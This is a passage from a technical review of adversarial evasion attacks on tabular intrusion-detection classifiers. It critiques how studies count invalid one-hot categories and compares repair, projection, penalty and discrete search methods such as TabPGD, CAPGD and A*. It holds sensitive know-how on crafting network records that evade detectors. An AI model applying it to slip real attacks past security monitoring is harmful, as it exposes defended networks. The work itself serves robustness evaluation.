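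Clipping would have removed the range violations in the one-hot columns and some impossible numerical values, such as the −200 megabytes received in one DeepFool example and the −22 second duration in one FGSM example. It would hardly have helped with the other two criteria. A clipped block keeps its original valid pattern only if the attack pushes the active column up and all the others down. If both directions were equally likely for each column, this would happen 1 time in 8 for the protocol block, 1 in 2,048 for the flag block and about 1 in 10²¹ for the service block. Clipping can therefore greatly reduce the out-of-range percentages while leaving almost every FGSM example invalid.

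When the permitted range comes from the test set, the column for a service that never occurs there has a range of 0 to 0, so even a valid swap to that service would count as out of range. Taking the range from the field's definition avoids this. For example, the time-to-live field of an internet packet has 8 bits and cannot exceed 255, so the value of 474 from the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack is impossible in any dataset.

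JSMA changed only about two columns per example, which explains its low percentages for out-of-range values. On each of the three datasets, its percentages for non-binary values and for multiple active categories are nearly equal, so most of its failures probably came from raising a second category alongside the original one. This rarely happened on CIDDS-001.

The counts for JSMA also vary between audits. In the 2020 audit, 67.29% of JSMA's NSL-KDD examples had non-binary values and 67.27% had several active categories, more than twice the 2022 figures. The share of Carlini–Wagner L∞ examples with several active categories rose from at most 0.8% in 2020 to 28.26% in 2022. Both audits used the same dataset, the same library and similar networks, so retraining the model or changing minor settings can evidently shift these figures a lot. Researchers who want to rank attacks by validity should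 repeat the count over several trained models.

### Detection rates that add up to 100%

The detection rates in the 2022 audit raise a further question about which records it counted, because the rates before and after the FGSM attack add up to 100% on each dataset, within rounding. On NSL-KDD, the model detected 74.20% of malicious records before the attack and 25.80% after it. The rates were 88.01% and 11.99% on UNSW-NB15, and 99.52% and 0.47% on CIDDS-001. BIM and JSMA gave almost the same rates as FGSM, and Merzouk writes that no clear justification for this coincidence is known.

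The sums suggest that these attacks flipped the model's prediction for every record. The model then classified the connections it had detected as benign and the ones it had missed as malicious. This would happen if the software pushed each record away from the model's prediction instead of its true label. It would also explain why three quite different attacks ended at the same detection rate, since all of them would have succeeded on every record.

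If so, the remaining 25.80% on NSL-KDD overstates the model's robustness to these unconstrained attacks, since an attacker would not perturb a connection that already goes undetected. The violation percentages may have the same problem, because if they cover all the perturbed records, about a quarter of the NSL-KDD records they count are connections that needed no perturbation. An audit should therefore perturb only the malicious records that the model classifies correctly, and count violations among the resulting examples that evade it.

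### Fractional values in a single category

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack has the oddest row in the table. Practically all its examples contain non-binary values, yet none has several active categories.

The test must have counted even very small values as active. FGSM never raised an inactive column above 0.1, and DeepFool's largest changes on UNSW-NB15 averaged 0.01, yet both scored 100% on this criterion. A lenient test can't explain these results, since a threshold of 0.5, for example, would find only one active category in a block such as (0.9, 0.1, 0). The L2 attack must therefore have left the inactive columns at zero, or extremely close to it.

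The 2020 audit found that the Carlini–Wagner attacks mostly changed the entry for the category the record already had. For example, the L0 attack produced a value of 1.81 in the telnet column, and the L2 attack produced 1.84 in a binary field that records whether a user logged in. The same kind of change to a protocol block might produce (1.84, 0, 0) or (0.4, 0, 0).

The way programmers implement the attack may explain this. To keep each coordinate between 0 and 1, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a library of attack code, writes the input as

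x = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searches over w instead of x. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x cannot leave its interval. The slope of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 in the middle of the interval but only about 0.000002 when x is 0.000001. A column that starts at the edge of the interval therefore barely moves.

This would explain why the zeros stayed at zero. A column at 1 would also be stuck if the interval ended at 1, but values such as 1.84 show that the audit's interval was wider. Software might set the upper limit to the largest value anywhere in the data, which can exceed 1 when test records are scaled using the training set. The active column could then move in either direction, while the inactive columns would still be at the lower limit. This explanation fits the L2 and L0 results, but not those of the L∞ attack, which often activated several categories on two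 of the datasets.

Counting active categories is not enough to establish validity. The vectors (1.84, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0) each have one active category, but neither encodes a valid protocol.

### A filter that converts values before testing them

Grini and colleagues measured how much of an attack's effect remains after removing the invalid examples. They trained a network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD and attacked its malicious records with FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, Carlini–Wagner and ZOO. Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid, depending on the attack. Filtering these out reduced severity, the paper's measure of how badly an attack affects a classifier, by 52.49% to 99.84% for most attacks.

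These results depend heavily on how the filter works. It casts the binary and protocol columns to integers, then keeps an example if the tcp column is 1, the udp and icmp columns are 0, the binary columns hold 0 or 1, and at least one TCP service and one TCP flag are set to 1. The paper's text describes the first step as rounding to the nearest integer, but in most programming languages casting to an integer drops the fraction, so 0.9 becomes 0.

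The table compares the two conversions with the Merzouk audit's test for several active categories. All six protocol blocks are invalid before conversion.

| Block from the attack | Several categories? | After casting | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, −0.1) | yes | (0, 0, 0), invalid | (1, 0, 0), valid |
| (1.1, 0.1, −0.1) | yes | (1, 0, 0), valid | (1, 0, 0), valid |
| (1, 0.3, 0) | yes | (1, 0, 0), valid | (1, 0, 0), valid |
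| (1.84, 0, 0) | no | (1, 0, 0), valid | (2, 0, 0), invalid |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | no | (0, 0, 0), invalid | (0, 0, 0), invalid |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | yes | (0, 0, 0), invalid | (0, 1, 0), valid |

For an attack with a budget below 0.5, rounding restores every one-hot block, so no block would fail. With casting, a TCP record's protocol block fails if its active column falls at all, even to 0.999, and passes if the column stays at 1 or rises. The same applies to the record's service and flag. If each of the three active columns were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, seven out of eight records (87.5%) would fail. The published maximum of 80.3% is compatible with casting, but hard to reconcile with rounding unless the attacks made large changes.

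The filter also differs from the paper's definition of validity. The definition requires each block to sum to 1, but the printed algorithm requires only at least one active service and flag, so a record with two TCP services can pass. It doesn't check the range of numerical fields. It also keeps only TCP records, so it would reject an unmodified UDP or ICMP connection. Its inputs include lists of UDP and ICMP services that the printed steps never use, so the actual code may have had branches for those protocols. Running the filter on the clean records would show whether it accepts UDP and ICMP connections.

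### Two verdicts on Carlini–Wagner

Grini and colleagues found that Carlini–Wagner produced the lowest share of invalid examples, while in the 2022 Merzouk audit nearly every example from the attack's L2 version was invalid. Both findings can be right because the two studies tested validity differently. The Merzouk audit tested the values as the attack left them, so 1.84 in the tcp column was both non-binary and out of range. The Grini filter would convert that value to 1 before testing it, and would not reject a record for an out-of-range byte count. Since the L2 attack left inactive categories at zero, the converted block would be a valid one-hot vector whenever the active column had stayed at 1 or increased.

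Casting helps JSMA in the same way. If JSMA raises a second category to 0.3, the Merzouk test counts several active categories, while casting removes the change. This may be why Grini and colleagues consider JSMA the most practical of their attacks. Their filter effectively repairs some examples and discards others, so its count of invalid examples is not comparable with a count made on raw outputs.

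### What the fall in severity measures

The severity figures need similar care. Grini and colleagues also tested the examples made against their network on other classifiers and found the following severities before and after filtering.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.09 → 1.61 | 53.80 → 1.70 | 36.32 → 25.55 | 35.84 → 25.55 |
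| Decision tree | 32.56 → 2.26 | 37.96 → 2.35 | 36.99 → 23.29 | 32.83 → 23.29 |
| Random forest | 42.11 → 4.18 | 48.03 → 4.27 | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 35.77 → 0.76 | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 |

The paper calls the fall from 53.80 to 1.70 a reduction of 52.10%, so it reports differences in percentage points. The range of 52.49% to 99.84% for the original network may also be in percentage points.

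The decision tree's drop from 32.56 to 2.26 may overstate how much the constraints protect it, because some of the discarded examples may have been repairable. If the tree's cuts lie at 0.5 and the FGSM budget was below 0.5, the fractional categories did not affect its predictions. The changes to the numerical fields must have fooled it, and they would have done so equally well with the original one-hot blocks restored. Rounding would have saved such an example, but a filter would discard it because its tcp column is 0.9. The numerical fields would still need their own checks.

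For k-nearest neighbours, which labels a record by the most similar training records, the severity of JSMA rose from 35.39 to 44.13. Removing examples cannot increase the number of successful evasions, so either the conversion to integers turned some failed examples into successful ones, or the researchers divided by the number of surviving examples instead of the number of attacked records. In the second case, an attack that produced only one valid example would have a severity of 100% if that example succeeded. The feasible success rate avoids this by dividing by the number of attacked records.

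The choice of filter also affects a broader claim in the paper. When Grini and colleagues attacked a convolutional network instead of their original one, PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid examples, which they attribute to the greater robustness of complex models. Casting may be a simpler explanation. If the sign of this network's gradient consistently makes the attacks lower the tcp column, that column's value in every TCP record ends up slightly below 1 and becomes 0 when cast, so the record fails the filter. With rounding and a budget below 0.5, the one-hot blocks of all those records would have passed. Repeating the count with rounding would show whether casting caused the result.

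## Repairing one-hot blocks after or during a gradient attack

Instead of filtering out the fractional vectors that an attack produces, a researcher can repair them by mapping each invalid block to a valid one, then run the corrected record through the model again. The researcher has to choose how to repair a block and when to do it, because repairing at the end of an attack and repairing after every step fail in different ways.

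### Rounding each column or taking the largest

The simplest method rounds each column of a block to 0 or 1 independently. This restores the original category if the attack moved every column by less than 0.5. Larger changes can leave the block with several categories or none. Setting the largest column to 1 and the rest to 0 always leaves exactly one category.

| Block after the attack | Independent rounding | Largest coordinate |
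|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.9, −0.2) | (1, 1, 0), two categories | (0, 1, 0), udp |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0, 0), no category | (1, 0, 0), tcp |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0), udp | (0, 1, 0), udp |

If the columns are non-negative and sum to 1, at most one can exceed 0.5, so rounding cannot produce two categories. Rounding can easily leave the block with no category, especially if the block is wide. With 70 services, the largest column can be as low as 1/70.

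The largest-coordinate rule does not resolve ties, which are common after FGSM or PGD because those attacks use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose a linear detector gives tcp a weight of 1.2, udp −0.1 and icmp −0.8. An FGSM step of 0.6 turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.6, 0.6). Software that picks the first tied column chooses udp, which lowers the maliciousness score by 1.3, although icmp would lower it by 2.0. Breaking ties by the size of the gradient would select icmp.

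### Projecting onto the simplex

Another method moves the block to the nearest point, in L2 distance, whose columns are non-negative and sum to 1. To do this, it subtracts the same number τ from every column and replaces any negative result with 0. The following steps find τ for a block z with k columns:

1. Sort the columns from largest to smallest, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ u_k.
2. For each j from 1 to k, compute t_j = (u₁ + … + u_j − 1)/j.
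3. Find the largest j for which u_j > t_j, and set τ = t_j.
4. Replace each zᵢ with max(zᵢ − τ, 0).

For the block (0.7, 0.9, −0.2), the calculation runs as follows.

| j | u_j | Sum so far | t_j | Is u_j > t_j? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 | yes |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.133 | no |

So τ = 0.3, and the projected block is (0.4, 0.6, 0). This is still fractional, so the researcher has to discretise it, usually by taking the largest coordinate. That gives udp, as it would have without the projection. Subtracting the same number from every column never changes which column is largest, so a single projection at the end of an attack doesn't change the result. Projection makes a difference only during the attack, where it changes the points at which the attack computes gradients.

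For a linear detector, keeping the attack on the simplex is a clear improvement. The score of a point on the simplex is a weighted average of the real categories' scores, so no mixture can score lower than the lowest-scoring category. In the earlier example with 70 services, unclipped FGSM lowered the score by 0.35, although changing the service could lower it by at most 0.1. An attack that stays on the simplex can't lower it by more than 0.1 either. Neural networks are not linear, so a mixture of categories can still fool one when no real category would.

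The researcher also has to check the perturbation budget after projecting. Projection never increases a block's L2 distance from the original, because the original is on the simplex, but it can increase the L∞ distance. For example, projecting (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which raises the L∞ distance to tcp from 0.3 to 0.4.

### When repair reverses the misclassification

Repair changes the input, so it can change the label back. Take the linear detector from the previous section, which has weights of 1.2 for tcp, −0.4 for udp and 0.3 for icmp, and suppose an attack reaches the protocol block (0.55, 0.45, 0). The block adds 0.48 to the score. If the attack has also lowered the contribution of the other fields to −0.6, the total is −0.12 and the detector labels the connection benign. Repair restores tcp, which raises the total to 0.6, and the detector labels the connection malicious.

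The attack was close to a valid solution. If it had raised udp to 0.51 and lowered tcp to 0.49, repair would have chosen udp and the total would have been −1.0. It stopped earlier because the fractional vector already evaded the detector. Attacks that stop at the first misclassification, or that minimise the size of the perturbation, tend to end at fractional vectors like this one.

One safeguard is to repair a copy of the vector after every step and test the copy, while the attack continues from the unrepaired vector. The attack stops only when the repaired copy evades the model and is within the budget. This adds only one model query per step, and it can find successful examples that repairing only the final vector would miss.

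### Why repair at every step can freeze the category

Repairing the vector after each step ensures that every gradient comes from a valid record, but with small steps the category can never change. An L∞ step of size α lowers the active column by at most α and raises any other by at most α. If α is below 0.5, the original category's column is still the largest, so repair restores the original block. Each later step starts from that same block and is undone in the same way.

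Suppose the attack takes 100 steps of 0.01 against the linear detector. Without repair, udp overtakes tcp at step 51. With repair after each step, the protocol stays tcp regardless of the number of steps or the total budget, because no single step is large enough to change it. The numerical fields keep their changes, so the attack may still succeed on some records, and its output doesn't show that it never tried another protocol. An attack that takes L2 steps would have to move the protocol block by more than 0.707 in a single step, and all the columns share that step's length.

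Projecting onto the simplex after each step avoids this problem. In the same example, the block becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0) after one step and (0.98, 0.02, 0) after two, and it reaches udp at step 100.

### Keeping the progress

The procedures differ in where they compute the gradient and in what they carry forward to the next step.

| Procedure | Gradient computed at | Next step starts from |
|---|---|---|
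| Repair at the end | fractional vector | fractional vector |
| Project each step, discretise at the end | mixture of categories | mixture of categories |
| Repair at every step | valid record | valid record |
| Keep a continuous copy | valid record | continuous copy |

The last procedure stores a continuous copy of the block beside the valid one. At each step, the attack repairs the copy to get a valid record, computes the gradient at that record, and adds the update to the unrepaired copy. With steps of 0.01, the copy of the protocol block drifts from (1, 0, 0) towards udp while the model's input remains tcp, and at step 51 the valid record switches to udp. The gradient at tcp only estimates the effect of switching to udp. If the estimate is wrong, the gradient at udp may push the copy back, and the attack can alternate between the two categories, so it should keep the best valid record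 it finds.

Taking larger steps in the categorical columns also prevents freezing, and the numerical columns can keep their small steps. A step of 0.6 turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.6, −0.6), which the repair immediately converts to udp. The drawback is that each choice of category depends on a single gradient.

A penalty discourages invalid values without forbidding them. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, translate each rule into a function that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. A rule that a value must come from a list becomes the distance to the nearest value on the list, and an equation becomes the absolute difference between its two sides. Applied to a one-hot block, these translations give

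penalty(z) = Σᵢ min(|zᵢ|, |1 − zᵢ|) + |Σᵢ zᵢ − 1|.

This penalty can cause a milder form of freezing. Along the edge from tcp to udp, it rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. In the first half, it increases by 2 for each unit of movement, while the linear detector's score falls by 1.6. An attack that minimises the score plus λ times the penalty will therefore never leave tcp if λ is above 0.8. With a small λ it crosses easily but may not end on an exactly valid block, so a final repair is still needed even if λ is well chosen. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 when they ran C-PGD, an earlier attack that relies on penalties.

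### TabPGD

TabPGD is the perturbation step of CaFA, which afterwards adjusts the examples to satisfy rules mined from the data. It uses a form of accumulation. Its budget ε is 1/30 of each ordered field's range, its step is ε/100, and it runs for about 100 iterations. After a random start within the budget, each iteration does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current record.
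2. It moves each ordered field by 1/3,000 of its range, following the sign of the gradient, and rounds whole-number fields.
3. It adds the gradient for the one-hot columns to a running total, then sets each block to the category with the largest total.
4. It clips the ordered fields to their permitted range and to within ε of the original.
5. It stops if the model misclassifies the record.

The running total starts at zero for every category, whereas in a continuous copy the original category starts with a lead of 1. Against the linear detector, the gradient of the loss is proportional to (−1.2, 0.4, −0.3), so TabPGD switches to udp in its first iteration. TabPGD also uses the size of the gradient, not just its sign, which makes ties unlikely.

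Unless the original category is given an initial advantage, TabPGD tends to change many fields. In the algorithm as printed, every categorical field switches in the first iteration unless its current category has the largest gradient in its block. An extension called CWL0 reduces the number of changes by running TabPGD repeatedly. After each run, it scores every changed field by multiplying the change in each column by that column's gradient and, for a categorical field, adding up the products. For a swap from tcp to udp, the score is the gradient for udp minus the gradient for tcp. CWL0 then fixes the field with the lowest score at its original value and runs TabPGD again, up to 30 times. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that this cut the number of changed fields by up to half.

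With the usual cross-entropy loss, each gradient in the running total is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Other things being equal, a gradient taken where p = 0.5 counts about 500 times as much as one taken where p = 0.999, so the total mostly reflects records near the decision boundary. This seems sensible, because a change of category is most likely to matter for those records.

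TabPGD may freeze whole-number fields, a problem it avoids for categories. In the running example, the byte count has a range of 1,000, so a step is a third of a byte and rounding to the nearest integer cancels it. Any whole-number field with a range below 1,500 would stay where the random start put it. The code may round differently from the published description, so this is worth checking when reimplementing the attack. Simonetto and colleagues' 2023 rule can cancel even larger steps, because it rounds whole numbers back towards the original value to keep them within bounds. A byte count raised from 300 to 300.9 returns to 300, so if the rounding follows every step, any step smaller than a full byte has no effect.

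TabPGD needs a different version for TabNet, a neural network that represents each category by an embedding. At each step, this version moves the embedding as if it were a set of continuous fields, then selects the category whose embedding is nearest. A line search tries several step sizes and keeps the one that works best for the attack, so the step can be large enough to reach a new category.

TabPGD's ε limits changes only to ordered fields, so even at ε = 0 the attack could replace every category in a record. This affects how to read results such as those in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares neural networks with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples, and uses CaFA for the Adult, phishing and bank-marketing data. Its overview lists CaFA as an attack within an L∞ ball. If the paper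 keeps TabPGD's definition of the budget, ε limits only the changes to ordered fields, and low accuracy at a small ε may come from category swaps.

### CAPGD

CAPGD, or constrained adaptive PGD, combines penalties with a limited kind of repair. Simonetto and colleagues run it for 10 iterations with an L2 budget of 0.5. They start it once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, to reduce the risk that it gets stuck among invalid records. Each iteration does the following:

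1. It computes the gradient of the model's loss minus the penalties for broken rules.
2. It takes a step along this gradient and projects the result back to within 0.5 of the original record.
3. It adds momentum, by combining three quarters of the new movement with a quarter of the previous one, and projects again.
4. It repairs any field that an equation determines, by recalculating it from the other fields.

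CAPGD's first step has length 2ε = 1. At set checkpoints, starting after iterations 3, 5 and 6, the attack halves the step length if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the objective or if the best value so far has not improved. It returns the point with the highest objective it found.

CAPGD repairs features that must satisfy equations, such as "this field equals the sum of those two", and relies on penalties for other rules, so it does not repair one-hot blocks. An engineer could write part of the one-hot rule as an equation, with the last column equal to 1 minus the sum of the others, but the repair would then turn (0.9, 0.05, 0) into (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), which sums to 1 but is not one-hot.

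Recalculating a dependent field after every step does not stop an attack from progressing, because the free fields keep their changes. Simonetto and colleagues support this with an experiment in which they removed the repair between iterations of their CAPGD attack and measured robust accuracy, which is higher when the attack is weaker. On the credit-scoring data, robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet and from 2.6% to 17.9% for another network, VIME. The results barely changed on the phishing and hospital data, and on the botnet data CAPGD found no adversarial examples with or without repair. Repair at every step can therefore strengthen an attack considerably when it updates a dependent field, although it would block progress if it reset a category.

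If the one-hot columns hold zeros and ones, the published budget of 0.5 is smaller than both the distance of 1.414 needed to swap categories and the 0.707 at which repair can select a new one. CAPGD's first step, of length 1, could pass 0.707, but the projection then brings the record back to within 0.5 of the original. A swap would fit the budget only if preprocessing had scaled the columns down so that an active category was stored as 0.354 or less.

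The software's defaults are even smaller. TabularBench's *Attacks*, the documentation for a library that includes CAPGD, gives an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. For a combined attack that runs CAPGD first, the same page describes the default as 0.3 in one place and sets it to 8/255 in another. Both values are too small to swap one category for another when the categories are encoded as plain zeros and ones. The library passes inputs through a scaler, so before setting a budget, a user can change one category in a real record, apply the scaler to both versions and measure the L∞ distance between them.

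Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid example as a failed attack. If their validity check covers the one-hot blocks, CAPGD's successes at a budget of 0.5 must come from changes to numerical fields. The results then don't measure how the models respond to a change of category, and they would understate the models' weakness to an attacker who can make one. If the check does not cover the blocks, some of the successful examples may contain fractional categories, and the results could overstate that weakness.

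### What repair did to two attacks on CatBoost

Silva and colleagues used AURORA, their open-source tool for testing tabular models, to measure the effect of repair after an attack. They trained CatBoost, a model built from many decision trees, on four fields from the intrusion dataset GeNIS: the bytes sent, a maximum gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. They attacked 1,000 test flows with and without a final repair that rounded byte counts and kept only the category with the largest value in each block.

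| Attack | Misclassified without repair | Misclassified with repair |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| BoundaryAttack | 68.8% | 9.4% |

BoundaryAttack is another attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified input and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

These rates count every change of label, including benign flows that the model reclassified as malicious. An intruder needs the opposite change. Of the 94 flows whose label BoundaryAttack changed after repair, 59 went from malicious to benign.

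Repair reversed most of the successes of the targeted version of BoundaryAttack, which aimed for a benign label. The model labelled all 737 malicious flows benign without repair, but only 90 with it. Of the rest, it gave 628 the same label as before the attack and assigned 19 to a different type of malicious traffic. Repair took almost no time, but it wasted most of the roughly six minutes spent on the attack.

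The unrepaired values help explain the poor result. HopSkipJumpAttack left numbers as high as 247,739 in the connection-state columns, probably because it treated those columns as having the same scale as the byte count. If CatBoost splits such a column at 0.5, values of 2 and 200,000 have the same effect on the model. The largest-coordinate rule still selects the category with the largest number, even though differences between large numbers did not affect the model and so gave the attack no information about which category would work.

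The repaired examples may therefore succeed largely because of nearly arbitrary category changes. The median distance for repaired HopSkipJumpAttack examples was 4.0, the same distance that swapping both categorical fields would give. A useful control would replace each flow's protocol and state at random, without running any attack. If that also changed the predicted label for about 43% of the flows, the attack's search would have contributed little.

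### Why invalid attacks gave a better robustness score

AURORA reduces the influence of examples that are far from the original. It compares their distance D with a threshold T, which was about 4 in this experiment, and calculates the excess x = D − T. It then multiplies the attack's success rates by a factor:

- 1 if the distance is within the threshold
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is between 0 and T
- T/(20(x − T/2)) if x is larger than T.

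Unrepaired HopSkipJumpAttack examples had a median distance of 147.22, and the threshold was 4.03. The factor is therefore about 0.0014, which reduces their misclassification rate from 81.8% to the published 0.12%. The repaired examples were within the threshold and kept their full rate of 42.9%.

The robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate of targeted attacks, the adjusted misclassification rate, and the relative fall in accuracy, which AURORA does not adjust. The standard score averages each percentage over all the attacks, while the worst-case score uses the highest value of each. The third row below gives scores recalculated from the published results for each attack.

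| Attacks used | Standard score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Without repair | 83 | 73 |
| With repair, plus A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| With repair, without A2PM | about 82 | about 56 |

The model appears more robust under the unrepaired attacks because the adjustment removes nearly all their successes. Silva and colleagues present the score of 83 as a warning that a user could misjudge a model by testing it with unsuitable attacks. But under the formula, an attack that produced no usable examples still counts as evidence that the model is robust. It would be better to report that such an attack gave no result.

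Another problem with the worst-case score of 73 is that it mixes adjusted and unadjusted components, so it has no clear meaning. Almost all of the 27 points lost come from the fall in accuracy from 99.3% to 18.8%, which AURORA does not adjust even though the same invalid examples caused it. If AURORA adjusted that component too, the score would be close to 100. Without any adjustment, it would be about 12, nearly the same as the 13 under the valid attacks.

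Repair also explains less of the gap between 83 and 65 than it seems to, because only the repaired set includes A2PM, an attack that generates valid category combinations directly. Without A2PM, the repaired set's standard score is about 82. A2PM alone accounts for the worst-case score of 13. The standard score also depends on how many ineffective attacks the user includes. Zeroth-order optimisation changed no labels, and leaving it out along with A2PM would lower the score from about 82 to about 73, although the model would be no weaker.

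Silva and colleagues plan to enforce validity at every step instead of only at the end. For an attack like HopSkipJumpAttack, this would require as much care over step size as it does for PGD. If the software repairs each randomly perturbed query before sending it, and the perturbations are too small to change which column in a block is largest, every query will contain the same categories. The attack's gradient estimate will then contain no information about the protocol or connection state, and the attack will search only the numerical fields.

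## Changing categories directly so that every candidate is valid

If an attack only moves from one valid record to another, every candidate is structurally valid and needs no repair that could change its predicted label. The attack still has to find a combination of categories that evades the model, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly with the number of features.

### Trying every combination

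In NSL-KDD, a record can switch to 2 other protocols, 69 other services or 10 other flags.

| Fields swapped | Calculation | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 69 + 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 2 × 69 + 2 × 10 + 69 × 10 | 848 |
| 3 | 2 × 69 × 10 | 1,380 |

That makes 2,309 candidates per record, or about 52 million predictions for all 22,544 test records. A researcher can run that many on their own computer with a small network or a tree model, but this is much less practical for an attacker who has to send a real connection for every query.

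Enumeration works with any model, including tree models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. If none of the 2,309 candidates evades the detector, then no change of categories alone can. A swap that fails by itself might still succeed when combined with a change in byte count, so a thorough researcher would also run a numerical attack from each setting, including the original. With 10 gradient steps per setting, that takes 23,100 gradient computations per record.

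With n fields of d categories each, there are C(n, k) × (d − 1)^k ways to change exactly k fields, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k fields out of n. For 20 fields with 10 categories each, there are 180 ways to change one field, 15,390 ways to change two and 831,060 ways to change three. Trying all 10²⁰ possible settings is impossible, but trying every change of one or two fields takes little computation.

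### Estimating a swap from the gradient

A single gradient can rank all 81 single swaps at once. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the model's maliciousness score changes with column i. Swapping category i for category j lowers column i by 1, raises column j by 1 and leaves the rest alone, so to first order

change in score ≈ gⱼ − gᵢ.

The attacker picks the swap with the most negative value. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the same idea to change characters in text, but looks for the change that increases the loss most. It scores every possible character change with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

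For the linear detector with protocol weights of 1.2 for tcp, −0.4 for udp and 0.3 for icmp, the gradient equals the weights. The estimated change in score is −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6 for a swap from tcp to udp and 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 for a swap from tcp to icmp. Both estimates are exact because the detector is linear.

In a neural network, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the detector also has a hidden unit that adds 4 × max(0, z_udp − 0.5) to the score, where z_udp is the udp column. For a TCP record, this unit is inactive, so it doesn't affect the gradient. After a swap to udp, it adds 2 to the score.

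| Swap | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| tcp to udp | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| tcp to icmp | −0.9 | −0.9 |

An attack that trusted the estimate would choose udp, make the connection look more malicious, and miss the swap to icmp.

The size of the estimate is also unreliable if the attack takes the gradient of a probability. Suppose the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, and a swap lowers the score by 10. For a record with a 0.999 probability of being malicious, the estimated probability after the swap is about 0.99, but the actual probability is about 0.04. Taking the gradient of the score instead avoids this problem.

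If the columns are standardised, the estimate also needs a correction and becomes gⱼ/sⱼ − gᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of column i. Without this correction, the estimate is especially inaccurate for swaps to rare categories.

A simple safeguard is to use the gradient to choose a shortlist and then run the model on each shortlisted record. With only 81 swaps, the researcher might as well test them all. The gradient estimate saves far more computation in text, where every position can take any character in the alphabet. Ebrahimi and colleagues combine the estimate with beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step (ten in their main experiment). For a beam of width b and r changes, they need on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. Testing every change exactly would multiply that by the text's length and the size of the alphabet. They recompute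 the gradient after each change because one change can alter the effect of the next. Against a news classifier, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search tries every change to a single field, keeps the best one, and repeats with the remaining fields. On NSL-KDD, it needs at most 81 + 79 + 69 = 229 queries per record, about a tenth as many as full enumeration.

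A greedy search that accepts only improvements can miss solutions that need two swaps together. Suppose that changing the example record's service from http to domain_u raises its score by 0.2, because name lookups over TCP are unusual, and that changing only the protocol to udp raises it by 0.3. Together, the two changes make the record resemble an ordinary name lookup and lower the score by 1.5. The greedy search stops before making either change, but a search that enumerates pairs of swaps finds the solution.

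The usual guarantee for greedy search requires diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let F(A) be the largest increase in the model's loss that the attack can achieve by changing only fields in the set A. F is submodular if

F(A ∪ {e}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {e}) − F(B)

whenever B contains A and the field e is outside B. In words, being able to change one more field never helps more when the attack can already change others. If F is submodular and never decreases as the set grows, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase for the same number of fields. (The e in this fraction is the constant 2.718, not a field.)

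*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that submodularity holds for some popular neural text classifiers. The paper's supplement, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, states that without such assumptions the problem is NP-hard even for convex classifiers. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack* attributes the strong guarantees of earlier greedy attacks to submodularity and describes the general case as unclear.

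There is little reason to expect diminishing returns in traffic records. In the name-lookup example, being able to change the service doesn't help the attacker by itself but helps a great deal once the protocol can change too, which is the opposite of submodularity. The guarantee also covers only the size of the effect, so an attack can fail even when the guarantee holds. If the best set of swaps could lower a score by 2.0, a 63% guarantee ensures a fall of only 1.26, which is too small if evasion requires 1.5. However, greedy search is optimal for a linear model with no rules between fields, because the effect of each swap doesn't depend on the others.

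### Searching a graph of valid records

Greedy search doesn't undo a swap once it has made it. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes a more general search that can go back and try another route. It represents valid records as nodes of a graph and permitted changes as weighted edges. The attack looks for the path with the lowest total weight from the original record to any record that evades the model.

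Uniform-cost search examines records in order of their distance from the start, so the first evading record it reaches is the closest. A* search is usually faster because it adds an estimate of the remaining distance to the distance so far, and examines the record with the lowest total first. It still finds the closest evading record as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance.

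Kulynych and colleagues obtain such an estimate from the continuous space used by earlier attacks. Every valid record is also a point in that space, so the nearest valid record that evades the model cannot be closer than the nearest evading point in the space. For a linear model under L1 distance, the distance to the nearest evading point is the absolute score divided by the largest absolute weight. If the running record's score is 1.1 and no absolute weight exceeds 1.2, any evading record is at least 1.1/1.2 ≈ 0.92 away. The actual distance, for a swap from tcp to udp, is 2.

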